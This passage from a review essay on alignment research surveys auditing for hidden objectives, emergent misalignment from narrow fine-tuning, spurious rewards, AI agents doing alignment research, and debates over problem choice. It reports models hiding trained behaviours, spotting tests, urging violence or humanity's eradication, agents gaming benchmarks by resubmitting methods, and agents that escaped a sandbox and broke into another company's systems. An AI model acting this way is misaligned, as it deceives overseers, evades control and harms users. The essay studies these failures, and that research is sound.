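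The result is consistent with access being decisive, but it is weak evidence. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, it would be the team with the API a quarter of the time. With three teams in each access group, such a clean split would happen by chance only once in 20, and with four in each group, once in 70. A larger experiment would also reduce the effect of differences in the teams' skill, if the organisers assigned access at random.

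Adding more teams with the same access would still not show which kind of access mattered, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data. The data included the documents about reward models, so a team might have found the objective by searching the text, without examining any activations. Separating the effects of the weights and the data would require one team with only the weights and another with only the data.

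In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with an AI agent in place of the human teams. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave the agent one extra tool at a time. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool. At the end of each attempt it could offer ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

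| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model suggesting the openings | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a second model's help | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a second model's help | No | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations towards "honesty" | Yes | 22.3% |

The five tools that used activations raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group, and the best tools overall needed no activations. These results go against a simple reading of the 2025 experiment, that looking inside the model made the difference.

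Activations may still be useful to an auditor. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often underused a tool or failed to turn good evidence into a guess. A skilled person might do better with the same information. The successful tools also require more than an ordinary chat window. Anyone with the weights can drop the chat format and have a model continue raw text, but a closed model's customers can do this only if its developer allows it.

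Planted behaviours may also be easier to find by conversation than real ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that an auditing agent's success without internal access had a correlation of 0.79 with how readily the test model stated its planted bias. A model that never mentioned its objective would presumably be harder to audit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which gives auditors another reason to want evidence besides the models' answers. But in *AuditBench*, tools that had helped on easy models, including those that used activations, often made the agent do worse on the models best trained not to confess.

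Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much each kind of access helps. In one test, they trained small networks to recognise lies by four open-weight language models with between 24 and 72 billion weights. Access to one hidden layer made a large difference, and further layers added little. For kinds of lies missing from the training examples, more access sometimes made the detector worse, while making the detector larger still helped. An auditor may therefore need only partial internal access, at least for this task. More data and compute helped more than access did when estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently.

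### Studies that only a developer can do

Some of the most detailed work on large models has come from the companies that own them. OpenAI researchers trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, whose weights nobody outside the company can examine. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features inside a model influence one another and ultimately its answer.

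To make these graphs, the researchers trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, ran a prompt through it, and traced which features contributed to the next word. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. They then replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This replacement, a form of patching, is better evidence than the graph alone that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

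Outsiders could read the study but couldn't repeat it on the same model, just as the Berkeley scientists were kept out of the large protein laboratory. Anthropic later helped release free software for making attribution graphs on small open models, including Gemma 2 2B. Other researchers can use it to test the method, but they still have to take the findings about Claude on trust.

### Whether open models are a good guide to closed ones

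The best open-weight models are now fairly close to the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at about four months. If a finding depends mainly on how capable a model is, a researcher with the best open weights can study something close to the best closed models of a few months earlier.

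Most interpretability researchers work with models that are much further behind than the four-month lag in what they could download. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, 14 months before *AuditBench* appeared. Many papers use far smaller models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* says it used models of 2 to 9 billion weights to make its experiments more manageable, but these don't show whether much larger systems behave the same way. For most researchers, then, the four-month lag isn't the limiting factor.

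Equal test scores don't guarantee similar internals either. Some similarity is plausible because most language models are Transformers trained to predict similar kinds of text, but the direct evidence is mixed. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated a study of what happens inside a model when a false statement in the prompt conflicts with a fact from its training. The main results held up in the original study's models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, but the attention heads were much less specialised in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 small because researchers have studied it heavily, but notes that it may work qualitatively differently from larger models trained on more data.

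A method developed on a small model can still be useful on a large one, even if a particular circuit found in the small model is missing from the large one. Activation patching, for example, works the same way in any Transformer, and researchers can debug it cheaply on GPT-2 small before paying to run it on something bigger. This is a good reason to start small, but it is less convincing when nobody goes on to the larger model, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) says that large models, even open ones, can be too expensive for most academic laboratories. Researchers also need to check that a method is worth transferring, because *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that interpretability methods often do worse than simple prompting or fine-tuning at steering a model's behaviour. Some researchers have drawn broader conclusions from such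 results about which problems to work on.

Companies could let outsiders study their strongest models by releasing the weights, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) set out the safety case against this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*: nobody can recall a released model, and malicious users can remove its safeguards and use it where its developer can't see them. Through NDIF, researchers can patch activations without holding the weights, and Charnock and colleagues argue that companies could offer some internal access to closed models in a similar way. They acknowledge that even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, which is one reason companies hesitate.

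So far, outsiders often get much less than that, even after a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that they had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't send even a text prompt to the main model involved.

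## Alignment experiments on small and convenient models

Researchers who can't examine a company's model can often recreate the behaviour that worries them in a small open-weight model. The experiment may take minutes on a single rented chip, and anyone with the same model can repeat it. But a behaviour that appears in a small model may be weaker or absent in the models people actually use, or have a different cause there.

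### What an experiment costs

Training a neural network takes about 6 operations per parameter (weight) for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, run the token through the network. The other four work backwards to calculate how the activations and weights should change.

Suppose a group has 6,000 examples of a bad behaviour, each 300 tokens long, and wants to fine-tune a model with 14 billion parameters on those 1.8 million tokens:

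6 × 14 billion × 1.8 million ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is 40% of the peak speed of the GPU in the earlier roofline example, would finish the run in about six minutes. At a rental price of $3 an hour, the run costs about 30 cents. The table applies the same rule to larger experiments.

| Experiment | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
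| Fine-tune the 14-billion-parameter model once | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 6 minutes |
| Do so with 13 datasets and 13 harmless controls, three times each | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8 hours |
| Train a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 days |
| Train a 12-billion-parameter model from scratch on 300 billion tokens | 2.2 × 10²² | 1.7 years |
| Train a very large model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 years |

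Memory can be a bigger obstacle than speed. Training every weight in the usual way takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 224 gigabytes for this model, which is more than two 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. Most of the studies below use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The frozen model takes up 28 gigabytes, so training can fit on one GPU. LoRA also needs about a third less arithmetic than training every weight.

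Researchers outside the company that trained a model can study what fine-tuning does to the finished model. They can find out whether a dataset produces a bad behaviour, whether a test detects it, and whether more training removes it. They can't rerun the original training of one of the largest models to see which data or rewards led to its behaviour, so they have to study that question in a much smaller model or rely on the company.

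Testing the model can take more computation than fine-tuning it. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Answering eight questions 50 times each, at 300 tokens per answer, takes about 2% as many operations as the fine-tuning did. Answering 3,000 questions ten times each would take about 1.7 times as many operations as the fine-tuning, and another model would then have to grade the 30,000 answers. A group with a small budget therefore has a good reason to use few questions.

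Groups without their own machines can still work on large models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through the company's API. It also used Tinker, a commercial training service, to fine-tune Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters. Some public programmes, such as the US National AI Research Resource pilot, give academics computing time, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered safety researchers API credits.

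### A narrow bad habit that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then behaved badly when asked about other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that its answers included telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money, and advocating the eradication of humanity. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect.

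Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training a model on a narrow bad task makes it behave badly in general. This worries alignment researchers because companies routinely fine-tune models for particular jobs, and a flaw in the training data might do much more damage than anyone checks for.

How often the model misbehaved depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Even 6% is alarming for a model trained only to write bad code. Most later researchers used the eight questions.

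It was hard to find out why this happened in GPT-4o because nobody outside OpenAI could examine its weights. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) moved the experiment to much smaller open-weight models and replaced the insecure code with three sets of harmful advice, on medicine, personal finance and extreme sports. *Chasing Emergent Misalignment, Part 2*, a blog post by someone trying to reproduce the effect, reports that these datasets caused stronger misalignment than insecure code, even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Fine-tuning a model of that size on 1.8 million tokens would take the chip in the example about 14 seconds. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* (2025), another group reported the effect in small open models fine-tuned on dangerous medical advice.

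Small models can give misaligned answers at high rates. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of Turner's datasets. On 168 questions about other subjects, 26.8% of its answers were misaligned after the medical training, 34.5% after the financial and 27.3% after the sports. Llama and Gemma models seem less susceptible. *Position* (2026), which argues for stronger evidence in this area, cites rates below 10% from Turner and colleagues for these models after training on the sports data.

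### How the cheap version spread

A newcomer could soon download a small model, the three datasets, the eight questions and the instructions for the AI judge. Together they formed a standardized package like the one in oncogene research, but with a puzzle instead of a theory. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used the package in a typical way, with all three datasets from Turner and colleagues and the eight questions, each asked 50 times. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

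Open weights also let researchers look inside the models for the cause of misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir, at a university in Lahore, compared the attention heads of their three fine-tuned models with those of the original. They replaced the output of five heads in each fine-tuned model with the original model's output, a form of activation patching. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. The test used only nine questions, but replacing randomly chosen heads had much less effect.

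Researchers meanwhile kept finding new kinds of training that caused misalignment. Domingues and colleagues list incorrect advice in many fields, rewards for cheating on harmless tasks, and even statements of unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Most of these studies measured the effect in the original way. Domingues and colleagues argue that this makes the findings hard to compare, because the measured rate of misalignment depends on the questions, the judge and the cutoffs.

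The choice of denominator alone can change the reported rate of misalignment. In an experiment with harmless data about tastes, *Position* collected 1,200 answers, of which 918 were coherent and 54 were misaligned. It reports the misaligned answers as 5.9% of coherent answers, but they are 4.5% of all answers. Haseeb and Tahir divided by all answers and required a coherence score of at least 70, so their rates and those in *Position* measure slightly different things.

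### What the convenient datasets got wrong

Turner's datasets may work so well partly because they resemble the test, since they consist of people asking for advice and most of the eight test questions invite advice or opinions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this by changing the form of the training data but not its content. For instance, they rewrote the bad medical advice as code and the insecure code as advice. Misalignment fell in every case, by 52.5% on average.

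In one of the cases behind that average, turning insecure code into advice reduced misalignment, though it should have increased it if resemblance to the test were all that mattered. So Li and colleagues' summary, that advice works better than code, doesn't fit all their results. Rewriting a dataset may weaken it in other ways, for example by making the harm less obvious.

They also have stronger evidence that resemblance matters. They measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The further away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. So the misbehaviour spreads mostly to questions whose activations were already similar to those of the training data.

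The shared datasets also seem to have led researchers to an explanation that was too general. An earlier study had found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had almost the same "misalignment direction", a pattern in their activations that goes with bad answers. Li and colleagues found the same when both datasets consisted of advice. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. The attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir found in all three of their models may likewise be a feature of advice datasets rather than of emergent misalignment in general.

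Other results turned out to depend on details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in answer length. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed each of Turner's datasets with an equal amount of ordinary chat and fine-tuned two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on each mixture. Only one of the six resulting models was clearly misaligned, at 18%.

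### Whether small models are a good guide

The two broadest comparisons found different effects of model size. In one, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They trained each model twice from different random starting points and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. Only the two largest chat models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67.

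Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much worse it behaved afterwards. Their score measures how far fine-tuning moved each model from its original behaviour (0) towards the worst possible result (1). A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model scored 0.565 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.306. The two newest models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, scored 0.001 and 0.079.

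These results conflict less than they seem to. The second study tested models only up to 70 billion parameters, so it can't show whether something changes above 200 billion. The studies also used different data, and the original insecure code seems to have little effect on small models. Across Domingues and colleagues' eight models, it produced an average misalignment rate of zero on Betley's eight questions, although other tests showed an increase in discrimination. Someone who had tried only that dataset on a small model could have concluded that small models were immune.

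The near-zero score of one new model could mean that developers are getting better at preventing the problem. But the standard method may also have had less effect on this model, because it has an unusual design and LoRA changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers.

Despite these problems, the eight questions are a reasonable measure. Domingues and colleagues built a test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. Across 104 fine-tuned models, its overall score correlated at 0.84 with the rate on the eight questions. The short test was much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates on it, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. The short test is therefore enough to estimate roughly how strong the effect is, but a researcher who wants to explain the effect needs the longer one.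 Even this study trained each combination only once, because repeating all 104 would have needed much more computing.

Small models let researchers find useful things quickly. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that misalignment usually appeared after a model had learned most of its coding task. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping training earlier would have avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. A company could try that on its own models without knowing why emergent misalignment happens. But they needed models far larger than the usual ones to see the effect consistently with insecure code, so researchers who used only small models would probably have missed part of the pattern.

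The number of follow-up papers also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If ten groups use the same three datasets and eight questions, their results can all have the same flaw. Two studies with different data and questions might provide stronger evidence.

### When random rewards improve a model

Relying on one popular model can mislead researchers, just as relying on one popular dataset can. The clearest example is in mathematics, where many groups train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program rewards the correct answers, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Qwen models became the usual choice because they were open and good at mathematics.

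In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with progressively worse ones. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, initially answered 49.4% of the 500 problems in MATH-500 correctly.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
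| Nothing, since a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced a gain of more than 20 points. A group that had seen a 20-point gain from a new reward it had invented would probably have published it. The same bad rewards nearly always failed on Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues then tried two published training methods that needed few or no correct answers. Both did well on Qwen models but often brought no gain on other models.

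The Qwen model's behavior before training partly explains why random rewards raised its score. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. If it had used code every time with the same accuracy, its score would have risen by 11.5 points, more than half the gain from random rewards. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points. After training with random rewards, it used code more than 90% of the time.

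Random rewards favour good and bad answers equally, yet they still push the model in a particular direction. Shao and colleagues attribute this to a limit in the training algorithm that stops a single update from changing a token's probability by more than a set proportion. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, but a token at 90% would reach the limit only at 108%, so the limit never stops it from rising. Over many random updates, the model drifts towards what it already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues switched off the limit, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model.

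Others think the model had seen the test problems in training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the Qwen model on newly made calculations and found that only correct rewards gave steady gains. Shao and colleagues themselves found that the weaker rewards added at most 4.5 points on a 2025 mathematics competition written after the models were trained.

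Researchers have not settled on either explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a third group argues that the limit's effect is too small to matter and that strong models outside the Qwen family improve too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using random rewards to find out what a model can already do. Whichever explanation is right, a gain on one Qwen model was poor evidence that a new reward worked.

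This matters to alignment researchers because they use Qwen models a great deal. Haseeb and Tahir used only Qwen models, as did Li and colleagues for four of their six models. Adding a second model family to a fine-tuning study may take only minutes of computing, so limited money is a weak excuse for leaving it out.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

Cheap experiments with clear scores also suit AI agents, which can run hundreds of them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten bad behaviours in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included flattering users, lying under pressure and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method,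 ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and saw the score before trying again.

The researchers measured each behaviour with three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. For example, a method that closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 25% on another scores 40%, the square root of 0.64 × 0.25. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent can't succeed by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

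For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method also improved on the untrained model in a benchmark the agents had not been told about. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, and did so on all seven behaviours for which people had submitted one. An agent cost about $4 an hour in API fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

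Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people submitted their ideas without seeing a score, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of about 150. If 150 equally good methods had scores that differed only by luck, the top score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Of the 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods, 26 were agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The hidden benchmark makes it unlikely that luck explains all of the improvement, but it doesn't show that people would have lost if they had been able to revise their ideas.

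The agents made many attempts, but most used similar methods. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach that already dominated the literature. For power-seeking, 95% used one family of methods. Two extra agents were required to propose something novel. They scored at least as well on the benchmarks, but in conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better for power-seeking and worse for flattery.

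In a further test, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, the agent raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests the approach isn't limited to tiny models. Only Anthropic could allow this experiment, and Chen did the work on the company's fellowship programme.

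### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and the other about a model for tables of data. For each, an agent had six days, $3,000 in API credits and access to GPUs to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

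The two agents did all the programming without help. They also proposed directions much like the human authors' own, but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their credits unspent. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these systems raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

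Both studies mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, so the different results can't simply reflect a better model.

| | Correcting known failures | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged success | Benchmarks | The authors of the original papers |
| Feedback during the work | A score after each attempt | Written AI reviews |
| Standard | Better than the untrained model, then better than human ideas | Good enough for a leading conference |
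| Attempts | 1,601 methods | Two papers, and a repeat of one with another model |
| Result | Success on all ten failures | Both papers rejected |

The comparison suggests that agents currently do better on problems whose success a program can score, but it doesn't show that they favour such problems. Even the difference in performance is uncertain, because the studies also differed in the standard of success and the number of attempts. Beating an untrained model is a lower standard than getting a paper into a leading conference, since a mediocre method can do it. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this could have biased the reviews, though they think the papers were too weak for it to matter. They repeated one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

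A better test would give two groups of agents the same alignment question, time and budget. One group would get a benchmark, and the other would get only a description of the behaviour to correct. Researchers who didn't know which agents had the benchmark would then judge all the methods. If the agents with the benchmark did much better, having a score would be the likely reason.

People already tend to give agents research tasks that can be scored automatically. In Kirgis and colleagues' table of 15 earlier projects, 12 used tasks that a program or an AI judge could score, and three relied on human judges. The table is a selection, so the proportion may not hold more widely. Chen and colleagues say they chose their problems partly because benchmarks existed and partly for safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks that are hard to check, agents could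 produce convincing research with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and so persuade everyone that an unsafe model is safe.

Agents could therefore make the choice between problems more lopsided without having any preference themselves. In the opening section's invented figures, B returned 10 for each unit of cost and A returned 5. If agents cut the cost of B to a tenth because a program can score the results, B returns 100 and A still returns 5. A funder who follows those figures will pay for more work like B, much as AI in the natural sciences has been applied mainly to topics with plenty of data. But if agents solve problems like B quickly, people will have more time for A. Nobody has yet measured which of these is happening in alignment research.

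Writing a good benchmark has become more valuable because it lets agents work, for $4 an hour, on a failure that only people could judge before. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test for it. They also suggest training a model to predict failures nobody has noticed yet. Those predictions would be harder to check, because if a predicted failure never appears, the prediction may have been wrong or may have prompted someone to prevent it.

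## The dispute over whether alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy

Cheap experiments and ready-made benchmarks attract people as well as AI agents, and some alignment researchers think most of their field chooses problems for this kind of convenience. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) argues that most people in AI safety work on problems because they are easy, rather than because solving them would remove a plausible obstacle to humanity's survival. He calls this streetlighting, after the joke about the lost keys.

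Wentworth takes this claim as given and asks how the field got into that state. He links to earlier arguments instead of making the case himself because, he says, answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages. He also grants that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. His explanation could apply even to a field that had chosen well, so it is worth considering even for someone who rejects his verdict.

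### How a field could drift towards easy problems

In Wentworth's main example, two new researchers each spend a few months on a problem. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when the evidence people see may be false. She learns why this is difficult, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges. He gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything that matters, but funders can see Bob's results far more easily than they can measure his effect on humanity's survival.

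Wentworth thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human abilities across most intellectual work, but who also needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is incompatible with racing. Another has views that could just about permit racing, so the executive adopts those, and his company dilutes them further. Wentworth names the executive and both advisers after well-known people in the field, but he offers no record of such a decision.

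Selection by funders can't explain why newcomers would prefer easy problems before anyone has rewarded them for it. Wentworth explains this with the example of Carol, who also starts on latent knowledge. She realises that an AI could tamper with its sensors and hide its failures, which would leave researchers with no warning and no reliable signal for training. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, can't see where to start, and flinches away to something easier. Afterwards she may say that the full problem is impossible, that her work is a useful small step, or that near-term AIs will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she never considers the question, because her friends treat her work as useful.

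Wentworth expects Carol to replace any justification that someone argues her out of. This makes his account hard to refute, because any reason she gives can count as another rationalisation. He mentions a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You on the first attempt. They apparently often made a simplifying assumption and then claimed the level was impossible without it. But a game level has a solution, and nobody knows whether Carol's problem does, so turning away from it is less clearly a mistake.

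He blames recruitment for bringing in so many people like Carol. As he understands it, alignment has recruited mainly from student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He thinks the typical science undergraduate in these clubs doesn't know enough to see how to approach the hard problems. He would recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He has only an undergraduate degree himself and says the skills matter, not the degree. In the comments he added that he mainly meant knowing a lot of applied mathematics, which lets people borrow a method from a similar problem.

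### The selection model in numbers

Wentworth gives no figures, but a made-up example can illustrate how far selection alone could shift a field. Suppose 1,000 researchers are split evenly between hard and easy problems. In each round, 10% of those on hard problems and 80% of those on easy problems get results and stay. The rest leave, and newcomers, also split evenly, replace them.

After one round, 50 people remain on hard problems and 400 on easy ones. The 550 newcomers split evenly, which brings the groups to 325 and 675. The number on hard problems then falls to about 246, 211 and 195 in the next three rounds, and eventually settles at about 182. By then, about 164 people leave each group every round and the same number of newcomers join it. About 18% of the field works on hard problems, though no newcomer preferred easy ones.

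The calculation did not include the value of the problems, so the field settles at 18% whatever a hard result is worth. Attempts at easy problems are eight times as likely to succeed. If a hard result is worth five times as much as an easy one, easy problems return more per attempt, and the field is right to favour them. If a hard result is worth 100 times as much, an attempt at a hard problem returns on average more than 12 times as much as an attempt at an easy one. The table in the opening section included value, chance and cost.

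Selection would have an even stronger effect on who counts as an expert. In the settled field, about 18 people working on hard problems survive each round, compared with about 655 working on easy ones. So about 97% of people with at least one round of experience work on easy problems, even though newcomers still split evenly between the two. If the experienced people also advise the newcomers, fewer newcomers may choose hard problems. If only a quarter did, the share of the whole field working on hard problems would fall to 7%.

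The table shows how some possible remedies would change the outcome.

| Change | Leave hard problems each round | Leave easy problems each round | Final share on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Funders keep half of everyone who fails | 45% | 10% | 18% |
| Funders keep half of those who fail on hard problems | 45% | 20% | 31% |
| New recruits succeed on hard problems half the time | 50% | 20% | 29% |
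| Three-quarters of newcomers choose hard problems | 90% | 20% | 40% |

Several commenters on the post wanted researchers to publish their failures, and a funder could reward people who document them well. But if half of all failures earn this reward, regardless of the problem, both departure rates fall by half and the split stays at 18% to 82%. The reward helps hard problems only if failures on them are more likely to earn it. A funder might justify rewarding those failures more often, since a careful account of why one approach to a hard problem failed could save other people years. The funder would also have to distinguish an honest failure from months of idleness, and one commenter doubted that large funders could.

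Wentworth's remedy looks better when we count results instead of people. If recruits succeeded on hard problems half the time, the field would get about 143 results on those problems per round instead of 18, but that depends entirely on finding recruits who are five times as likely to succeed. Rewarding failure only on hard problems would raise the number from 18 to about 31, although the model doesn't include anything people learn from one another's failures.

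The senior cancer researcher who told Fujimura that grants kept young scientists away from fundamental problems described much the same selection. Someone from a research group in Prague gave a more recent example in a 2026 online discussion. The group avoided work that might make AI systems more capable and studied the theory of agents made of other agents. It struggled to keep staff and raise money between 2023 and 2025. Its funding has since grown, so a group can survive this pressure, but groups that didn't survive are less likely to join the discussion.

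### Soares's complaint about research plans

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a similar complaint in 2022. He went through the field's plans and asked whether each would help with a problem he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will spread quickly to many new kinds of task, while the training that made it behave well will fail to carry over. He compares this to evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but didn't stop them from inventing birth control.

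Soares thought most plans assumed this problem away or tried to avoid it. One proposal was to train AIs to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. He objected that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable AI directed at any goal, and that truth is harder to specify as a goal than diamond, which is only carbon atoms in a particular arrangement. Another proposal was to train a decoder alongside an AI to report what the AI knows. He feared the decoder would fail just when the AI developed new concepts.

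He wrote most of these exchanges as imaginary dialogues and warned that he had probably misrepresented people, but one uses real messages from Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman. They were trying to study a small version of the alignment problem in an image classifier. In their training pictures, the facial expression always matched a word written on the image. They then showed the classifier pictures where the two disagreed, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. They wanted it to detect that either feature could explain its earlier labels and ask a person which one mattered. Armstrong said that after many years of philosophy and mathematics, practical experiments had become necessary and were already producing theoretical insights.

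Soares thought the method was worth using, but didn't see how it would help anyone direct an AI after the sharp left turn. The classifier could be a small version of the alignment problem or a different problem, depending on how future AIs develop, which the experiment can't show.

He forecast "death by problem not assailed". He blamed a shortage of attempts more than the difficulty of the problem, and said that a hundred fairly independent plans would make him more hopeful even if he doubted each one. Many unlikely plans can together have a good chance of success. If each has an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87% with 100 plans and about 6% with three. But people who don't expect a sharp left turn have no reason to count only the plans that address it. They may have considered his problem and rejected his forecast, rather than avoided the problem because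 it was hard.

### Whether easier versions lead to the hard problem

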